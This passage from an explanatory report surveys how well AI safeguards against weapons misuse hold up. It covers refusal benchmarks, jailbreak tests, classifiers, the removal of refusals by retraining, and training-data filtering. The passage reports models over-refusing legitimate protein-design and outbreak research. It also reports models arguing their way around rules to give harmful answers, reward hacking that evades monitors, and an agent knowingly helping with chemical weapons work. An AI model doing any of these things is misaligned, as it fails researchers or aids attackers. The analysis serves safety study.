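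### When later training rewards harmful answers

The most severe test is later training that directly rewards what the model has learned not to do. A developer could do this by accident with a faulty grader. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did it deliberately to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They first taught the model a short constitution that included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward harmful answers when requests were written in a particular style and penalise them when the same requests were worded plainly.

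The original model, which hadn't learned the constitution, gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in that style before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps and had almost caught up by 120. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the figure to 65% at 120 steps. The earlier training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed it about as much, so the protection doesn't seem to have come from that rule.

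The original model gave hardly any more harmful answers to plainly worded requests than before, so a developer who tested it only with such requests would probably have concluded that its refusals were intact.

When the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers, 92% of the time they first argued in their written reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request. In one case, the argument was that the item was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't restore their earlier refusals, and it made little difference whether the constitution had given reasons for its rules.

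A developer could watch for these excuses during training and stop when a model starts arguing its way around a rule. But a second experiment gives some reason for caution about monitoring. Models were trained with rewards for cheating on programming tasks, and on one of the two test sets, automatic monitors then caught fewer of the cheats by models with a constitution.

Khursheed and colleagues describe their harmful-answer training as very contrived, since half of the prompts in each batch were in the rewarded style. They also used only one fairly small model and taught it each constitution only once. Their results show what a badly wrong reward can do, and ordinary capability training is probably much gentler. In the earlier studies they review, some safety training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but in one case a small fraction of conflicting data erased it. They suggest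 that the safety training that lasted may have done so because the later reward didn't oppose it.

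## Tests of finished models: standard prompts and expert adversaries

Few outsiders can repeat a company's training, but anyone with an account can test the finished model. A model may refuse almost everything on a fixed list of prompts and still comply with an expert's request, because the expert can change the prompt after a refusal.

### Openly harmful requests

Anthropic tests each new Claude model on requests that plainly break its rules and publishes the percentage that get a harmless response. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, scored 99.78%. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the results, calls the test saturated, meaning scores are now too close to 100% to distinguish one good model from another.

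Scores haven't kept rising since then. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84% in April 2026, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to its system card. About 2.2% of its responses were harmful, nearly three times Opus 4.6's share of about 0.8%. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate of harmless responses as high. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than its other recent models.

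These scores are averages over many subjects, including self-harm and illegal drugs, so a model could do better or worse on weapons than its average. They also measure only how a model responds to a single, open request, not to repeated attempts. On harder requests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests, so a developer can sometimes improve both at once.

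Anthropic also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refused requests were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. However, Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless questions about designing proteins that outside researchers sent it.

### Changing only the protein

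That figure comes from Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*. Researchers at their company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, had noticed that the same routine biology prompt could get a useful answer from one provider and a refusal from another. Weidener's team wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the protein.

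One set asks for a new protein that will stick tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in the borderline version, and is a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. Official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins determine how each version is classified. The task is the same in each version, so it can't explain why a model would answer the benign one and refuse the dual-use one. The researchers also checked that the versions didn't differ noticeably in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one of them.

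In May 2026, the researchers sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. Three other language models judged the answers by majority vote, none of them from the company whose model was being judged. They sorted the answers into full help, partial help, indirect refusals that deflect the question, direct refusals, and replies with no real content. All three judges chose different labels for only 2% of the answers, and almost all of those disagreements were about the type of refusal. It is much easier to judge whether a model has refused than whether an answer is dangerous, and these judges didn't have to decide whether the help was correct or harmful.

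The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-trained model should refuse, asking for practical steps towards making something more harmful without giving a medical or defensive reason. Seven models, including all four Claude models in the test, refused on all 75 attempts. Three models refused only once in 75 attempts, so any misuse training they had did almost nothing to stop even people who ask openly.

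On the main set of 141 prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The table gives the rates for eight of the models, along with J, a score that measures how well a model distinguishes dual-use prompts from benign ones.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
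| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

### Why a high refusal rate can mislead

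The full name of the score is Youden's J, and its formula is

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here, sensitivity is the share of dual-use prompts that the model refuses, and specificity is the share of benign prompts that it answers. The same formula works for a smoke alarm. If an alarm goes off in 95 of 100 fires but also for 90 of 100 slices of burnt toast, its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.10, so J is 0.95 + 0.10 − 1, or 0.05. If another alarm goes off in 80 of the fires and for 5 of the slices, its J is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.75. An alarm that always or never goes off has a J of 0.

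Kimi K2.6 refused more of the 141 prompts than any other model, but it refused those about human proteins almost as often as those about toxins. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, ranked seventh for refusals but had the highest J.

Refusing more can also make a model worse at telling the prompts apart. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so its successor, Opus 4.7, could not improve on those. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, which seems right for these prompts.

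Like the overall score that Mu and colleagues used, J counts a needless refusal as heavily as a missed danger. A more serious problem is that the dual-use prompts still describe legitimate research. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin might be the start of an antidote, yet refusing to help design such a protein raises a model's sensitivity score. Grok's high score therefore shows that it detects regulated organisms and toxins, but is much weaker evidence that it would detect a malicious user.

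The score also counts partial help as a failure to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts, fully answered 16.2%, and gave partial help with warnings or omissions for 64.3%. Half of the 18 leading models often did something similar. Partial help is roughly what safe-completion training is supposed to produce. It could be the best response or a dangerous one, depending on what the model left out, which the judges weren't asked to assess.

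GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of the dual-use research prompts but only 10.7% of the openly harmful ones. Some of this gap may come from the grading, because a simple program scored the responses to the openly harmful prompts by looking for refusal phrases, and it can miss hedged refusals.

### Where Claude's refusals came from

After adjusting for the task and the type of target, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Claude models than for the others. The plausible range is wide, from about 6 to 78 times, because the test included only four Claude models. Of the 2,223 refusals by Claude models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the same reason code, the one for citing a safety policy. This uniformity gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic's training explains the difference.

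If the model assessed each request separately, its refusals would presumably give more varied reasons, perhaps the toxin in one case, the law in another, and missing information in a third. Weidener and colleagues think the uniformity points to a small set of stock refusals. They therefore attribute the effect to the access path, meaning everything between the user's request and the answer, including the trained model and any classifiers.

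Two other results support them. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every Claude refusal came back as a block by the surrounding system. In a smaller test, the researchers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The two Claude models tested refused every borderline and dual-use prompt whatever the instructions, whereas the refusal rates of three models from other companies varied by 27 to 87 percentage points.

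With human proteins as the target, the Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme, so refusals didn't depend only on whether a prompt named a dangerous organism. Either a trained model or a good classifier could distinguish between these tasks, which means RefusalBench can't show how Claude's parameters would respond on their own. We therefore can't treat the perfect score on openly harmful prompts as evidence that the misuse training works, or the many refusals of harmless prompts as evidence that it went too far.

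How the model was accessed may also help explain why Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test but 32.9% in this one, although the prompts also differed. Anthropic found that, even without a classifier, Claude Opus 5 handled some requests better with the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot than when outside software called the model directly.

### What over-refusal costs

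Biologists increasingly use a language model to run a chain of specialised programs, each of which needs the previous one's output. If the model refuses any step, the chain stops. A model that refused 5% of steps at random would finish only 36% of 20-step projects. Real refusals cluster on certain subjects, so some researchers would never notice them while others could hardly work. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

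Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a gentler way to block a request. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards trigger, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Fable 5 refused far more often when people tested it on science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On another test, of long tasks, the model refused about 35% and handed them to Opus 4.8 partway through. Both accounts can be true, because if 4% of sessions were about biology and the safeguards interrupted all of them, the average would still be below 5%.

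Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months after launch. A cut that large suggests that many of the original blocks did little good. The company kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

People need information on those subjects in an emergency, because someone trying to contain a virus has to ask some of the same questions as an attacker. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the country's main public health agency, during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents.

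Trusted access is the obvious remedy. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without its strong biology safeguards. This should work well for a public health agency that applies in advance, but less well for a small hospital laboratory that discovers the block during an outbreak.

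### What counts as beating a safeguard

These refusal rates all describe how a model responds to people who give up after it refuses, whereas an expert adversary test is meant to find out what happens when people keep trying.

Testers first have to decide what counts as a successful attack. The loosest definition is getting any prohibited information at all. A stricter one requires an answer that specialists consider accurate and detailed enough to be useful. An even stricter one requires a universal jailbreak, a single way past the safeguards that works for a whole range of prohibited questions. Building a weapon takes many steps, so a universal jailbreak is more useful to an attacker than one lucky answer, which would leave most of the work still to do.

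Grading under the stricter definitions has the same problems that Li and colleagues found with scientific answers. Specialists are slow, and automatic graders can rate a procedure as dangerous when it wouldn't work.

The effort testers needed matters as much as the result. A success after ten minutes and a success after a month of work by five specialists both show that the model's safeguards can be bypassed, but the first should worry a company much more. It also matters how expert the testers were, whether they had special access, and whether the company would have banned an ordinary user who behaved the same way.

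A single successful attack disproves the claim that nobody can get past a safeguard, but it doesn't show that a novice would find the same route or that the route still works after the company has repaired the safeguard. A failed attack proves less. If a model refuses all 75 prompts on a fixed list, a tester can calculate that its true refusal rate could still be as low as about 95%. Testers can't calculate a similar margin of error for a determined person, whose next idea isn't a random sample from a list.

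The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how much effort it takes to jailbreak a model as well as whether the attempt succeeds. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the work was getting harder. For biological misuse, a jailbreak took about 10 minutes to find in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

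That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and it should defeat most people who are merely curious. But seven hours is only a day's work for a skilled team, and if someone publishes the method, others can use it without repeating that work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this possibility. The company searches for universal jailbreaks that are already widely available, pays outsiders who report weaknesses, and fixes those it finds. This is a sensible priority for the threat it is considering there, individuals and small groups with limited resources, because they are the most likely to depend on someone else's method.

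Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. It later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Both judgements concern cyberattacks and the whole system of safeguards, so they are only indirectly relevant to whether training stops models from helping with weapons.

Results for biology look worse in a test by Cisco researchers, which the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026. The researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Constantin gives success rates of up to 88% and says that no model was fully resistant.

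The Cisco result conflicts less with the UK institute's figure of seven hours than it seems to. Information about biological weapons is a much broader target than detailed answers to a whole series of prohibited questions, and it can include a good deal that is in encyclopaedias. The result is good evidence that refusals on the subject are easy to get past, but a success rate doesn't measure how much the information would help someone make a weapon.

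### What the scientists were told

In April 2026, the New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given scientists alarming answers about biological attacks (reprinted in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). One of the scientists, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had been testing an unreleased model for an AI company he wasn't free to name. The model gave him a plan for an attack that included points he hadn't thought to ask about. The company then added some safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient.

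The other conversations were with products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One scientist, who asked the newspaper not to name him, requested instructions for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and Google's research tool wrote 8,000 words. He said the instructions weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with all three companies' chatbots and held back others he thought too dangerous to publish.

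The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University found some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus, and compared the task to taking a Swiss watch apart and putting it back together. But he, too, was concerned about experienced people using AI.

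All three companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model harmless and based on public information. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the virus, which suggests it thought some of those answers were worth preventing. OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples wouldn't meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic stressed the difference between "plausible-sounding text and giving someone what they'd need to act".

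Sanderford's distinction is the right one, but we can't tell from a transcript which side of it an answer falls on, because a transcript doesn't measure uplift. The scientists also chose which conversations to share, so we can't infer from a dozen transcripts how often a model gives such answers. And because these users could recognise a good answer, they are poor stand-ins for a novice but quite good ones for the skilled team.

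Two of the conversations are informative about refusals. In one, ChatGPT declined a request from Esvelt because the result would be too easy to misuse, but then largely fulfilled it. A tester who counted refusals by their opening words would have scored this response as a success for the training. Lyu and colleagues likewise found that an answer can begin as a refusal and turn harmful much later.

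In the other, Claude refused the newspaper's questions about a microbe that attacks crops and offered to continue with an older version, which answered in detail. Sanderford told the newspaper that the offer was deliberate, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Fable 5 hands over to Opus 4.8 for the same reason. This reasoning depends on the older model having less knowledge of the subject, and here the older model seems to have had enough to worry the people asking.

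### The same model with and without classifiers

Most of these tests evaluate the product as a whole. To find out how much the training contributes, someone has to run the same attacks on the model with and without its classifiers, which usually only the developer can do.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study published in early 2025, Anthropic researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects, generated examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. They then tried 10,000 machine-written attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time when the model had only its training to protect it, and 4.4% of the time when the classifiers were running.

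The training therefore stopped 14% of the attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. The classifiers also increased computing needs by about a quarter and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

The 14% comes from a hard test of the training, because many of the attacks used methods already known to work on language models. The same kind of training stops nearly all plain requests. In early 2025, classifiers stopped most, but not all, of the attempts to get around that training. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, about 340 people took part. Four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

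Training has improved since then. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on attempts to get past its safeguards against cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. The share of requests that Astra didn't refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. This is a large gain for the trained model itself, but the same may not hold for biology.

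OpenAI has also started to give the model some of the context that a single request lacks. Its system card for Astra (2026) describes training the model to be more cautious, and to refuse more kinds of dual-use requests, when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. This partly answers the argument that a model can't know who is asking, but it doesn't help against a skilled team whose account has never attracted attention.

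Companies' release decisions also show how far they trust the training. Anthropic knows more than anyone else about how well Claude's training works, and it doesn't rely on that training alone for its strongest models. In February 2026, it was still offering Claude Sonnet 4, which had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry, with little more than harmlessness training and a way for people to report weaknesses. For the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, it added classifiers, checks on anyone exempted from them, and protection against theft of the model. It rated the remaining risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. By November, it was offering Fable 5.2 to everyone because of the safeguards around it. It kept Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, for organisations it had vetted.

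### Models that operate a computer

Nearly all of these tests measure what a model writes in a conversation, but an agent can also open programs, fill in forms and search for files on a user's behalf. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that, in tests where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, it was easier to misuse than the company wanted. In some cases, the model knowingly gave a little help towards developing chemical weapons.

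"Knowingly" here means that the model recognised what the work was for and did some of it anyway, so the help can't be explained by the user hiding the purpose. Similarly, GPT-5.4 answered prompts that it could identify as risky when Uppaal and colleagues asked it about them afterwards. One possible reason is that most refusal training uses conversations, where the model can decide whether to help in its first sentence. An agent has to keep making that decision through a long series of clicks, each of which looks like office work. The help was minor, and a person could have done the same tasks without AI. But minor tasks are most of what an assistant does, and a model that will do a few of them for a weapon maker may do more.

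Later models have improved on related tests. OpenAI says that Astra, working as an agent, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask for help planning a violent attack or committing fraud. Anthropic found that, in its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

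## Models and design tools that users can alter

A company that runs a model on its own servers can retrain it, put a classifier in front of it, ban a user or withdraw it. The company gives up most of that control when it publishes the model's parameters. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, points out that anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy without an account or logging, and that nobody can recall the copies.

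The tendency to refuse that raters helped to train is stored in a model's parameters, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it too. But RLHF moves a model towards whatever its trainer rewards, and anyone can train a model whose parameters are public. Further training can therefore remove the model's refusals, often cheaply.

*Guardrails Under Test* reports a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet. The organisation asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism, giving each model each prompt once. Unaltered open-weight models weren't always worse than closed ones, since the two safest models were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But somebody had deliberately removed the refusals from two of the models tested, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. An open-weight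 model's refusal rate therefore applies only when users leave the model unaltered.

### What a model can do once it stops refusing

Without refusals, the danger depends mostly on what the model knows and how well it can use that knowledge. OpenAI investigated this before it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking. The company used its own training system and assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

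After retraining, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The original had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and better use of a web browser. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It hardly improved at hacking, partly because the original had never refused those tests.

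OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was one point better on one test and worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two were about equal. OpenAI had judged that o3 couldn't give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss before the retraining. It concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk.

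Retraining its own model to be more dangerous gave OpenAI a much better test than counting refusals. The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious, because OpenAI didn't retrain those models in the same way. But most of the tests were harmless substitutes for weapons work, and the specialised training data were limited. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each release is judged only by what it adds, a series of slightly better models could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

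Open-weight models have since become much more capable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the American developer's model Beam with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b. One test covers practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. A score of 31% beats the median expert, even though the experts answered questions chosen to suit their specialities. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and Beam scored highest.

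The models differed much more in how often they refused. On 398 high-risk biology requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless biology questions, so it wasn't simply refusing everything. Most of these models, though, answered most of the high-risk requests as released, so a user usually wouldn't need to remove the refusals to get an answer.

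Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds nothing material to what comparable open-weight models already provide. Wallace and colleagues warned about this kind of reasoning, which may be correct for each release even as the models used for comparison keep getting more dangerous.

Part of Reflection's evidence was a trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3 to plan a hypothetical biological project. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, and one Kimi user accounted for most of the difference between the groups. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't really support that, because it was small and had no comparison group working without an AI model. It also didn't test what a skilled person could do with either model.

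### Never teaching the model

Misuse training mostly teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, which is why further training can undo it quickly. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker would have to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, which was about 8% of the documents. In the last stage of pretraining, a milder version used a second model to keep harmless documents that the list alone would have removed. The full process, with both the list and the second model, needed less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

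The researchers measured the models' knowledge using questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the standard multiple-choice version of this test, a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge.

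The filtered models also resisted retraining on relevant scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best defence added after pretraining did. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid one of the defences added after pretraining.

Ten thousand steps gives only limited protection, because a later paper on protein models estimates that the computing for such an attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but argue that good training data would be harder to get. The biology texts they used came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. The need for data is a real obstacle for a novice, but it would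 affect a state programme much less, because the programme would have its own specialists and documents.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of hazardous text helped, but no combination they tried withstood someone both retraining the model and supplying the information. They point out that if a search tool can find the information, so can the user, which limits the uplift. That is less reassuring when the user can find the information but has difficulty understanding it.

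Filtering pretraining data probably works better against weapons knowledge than against rudeness or bias. In some earlier studies, removing toxic text from pretraining data made models easier to provoke into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge, whereas a scientific procedure depends on exact facts that appear in relatively few documents. If they are right, developers can remove the procedure by removing those documents, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that discarding whole documents can also remove useful material.

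Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data seems to do little to weaken its performance in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction, and found that the two performed about the same in biology.

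Deleting knowledge after pretraining would be more convenient, since a developer could wait until a test revealed a problem. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried several methods on harmless substitutes such as geography and the programming language Perl. No method achieved all three goals of removing the target, withstanding attack and leaving neighbouring skills intact. They conclude that deletion alone can't currently justify releasing an open-weight model.

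Developers can also actively suppress a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER* with medical knowledge, using models of up to a billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's performance as after filtering alone. This is a big improvement, but an attack could still be cheap. If the same factor applied to one that costs $100 in computing, the new cost would be about $2,000. Medicine is also an awkward subject to suppress, because most users want a model to know it.

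### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that in July 2026 the model was well behind the newest frontier models at hacking. That month, the newsletter Import AI (2026) quoted the British institute's warning that defenders had only a short time before today's leading hacking abilities might be available without the same safeguards.

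Moonshot released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. The company wanted to keep the model's general programming ability but avoid publishing a model that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

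Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also kept the model's score just below that of DeepSeek's model, which is also open-weight, so Moonshot achieved its aim by that measure. But K3.1 Pro still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. The removal reduced what would have been a 57-point gain by only about a sixth.

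This is probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that has become much better at reading code, using tools and correcting its own errors will be better at exploiting flaws even if it has seen few examples of it, so the skill is harder to remove than the examples.

The test covered only hacking, so it provides little direct evidence about weapons. The published scores also don't measure how easily further training would restore what Moonshot removed. By analogy, filtering should work best for weapons work that depends on rare facts, such as some of the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, and worst for work that depends on general engineering. For example, a developer could remove every document about missiles from the training data and still have a model that writes good control software for aircraft, much of which a missile designer could use.

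### Design tools have no conversation to refuse

Some of the AI systems most relevant to chemical and biological weapons are scientific design tools rather than chatbots. A chemist might use a program that proposes new molecules and predicts their properties. A biologist might use a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. These tools take in a structure or a sequence and return another one, or a score, so the user never has to state a purpose and the tool can't reply with a written refusal.

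The best-known warning about these tools came from the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes a system that proposed possible medicines and penalised those it predicted would be toxic. As a thought experiment for a conference on chemical and biological weapons, Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty so that the system favoured toxicity. Within six hours, it had listed 40,000 molecules, some of them known chemical warfare agents.

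The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Predictions of toxicity can be wrong, and an attacker with a list of molecules would still have to make, store and use one. But the experiment shows that a learned penalty gives little protection when somebody else controls it. The system had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, and the same ability could be used to find them. The bug that reversed the reward for GPT-2 had a similar effect by accident.

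Urbina and colleagues suggested offering such models through an online service, so the owner could control who used them and how. They also called for codes of conduct, better ethics training for scientists and a hotline for reporting misuse. Controlled access is the most useful of these measures against outsiders, because the owner keeps control of the scoring rule. It does not stop a company's own staff or someone able to build a similar system.

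Human feedback is less suited to these tools. Chemists could rate a tool's proposals, and the developer could train it to avoid the ones they considered dangerous. But the chemists would have to judge molecules that nobody has made, and their ratings would amount to a list of dangerous molecules. If the developer then published the model, a user could undo this training too.

Developers of protein and genome models have mostly relied on leaving data out of training. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The public version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters,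 with and without viral proteins.

Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and left them about as good on others, and the effect grew with model size. As the unfiltered models got larger, they became better at predicting how mutations affect proteins. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only 36% for viral ones. The effect varied a good deal between viral families, and even in the largest model, the researchers could be confident that these predictions had got worse only for retroviruses.

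Further training restored the lost performance almost entirely. For the largest model, this took at most about $80 of computing time, though in tests on a smaller model it also slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering moderately effective but not durable. Scarce data may be less of an obstacle here than it was for O'Brien and colleagues, because biologists routinely share protein sequences. The study measures how long the safeguard lasts, not how much harm it prevents, because predicting the effect of a mutation is far from producing a dangerous virus.

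Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that the developer can remove that part afterwards. The developer could then publish the reduced version and offer the full one through trusted access. Vaccine researchers need a model that understands viruses, so this would suit them better than a filter that removes the knowledge for everyone.

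Refusals become possible again when a language model operates the design tools. Weidener and colleagues describe one such system, ProteinMCP, which connects a language model to 38 tools and can run a protein-design project from start to finish. The model's refusal could be a real barrier for someone who doesn't know how to use the tools, but an expert can run them directly, and anyone can use an open-weight model instead.

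## Trials with human participants and forecasts by experts

Training a model to refuse prevents harm only if its answers would have brought someone closer to a weapon. So researchers need to measure uplift, which is how much a model's help improves a person's ability to build one, as well as how reliably the model refuses.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial works like the earlier example with bread, but the harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task. Experts then score the results, ideally without knowing who had access to the model.

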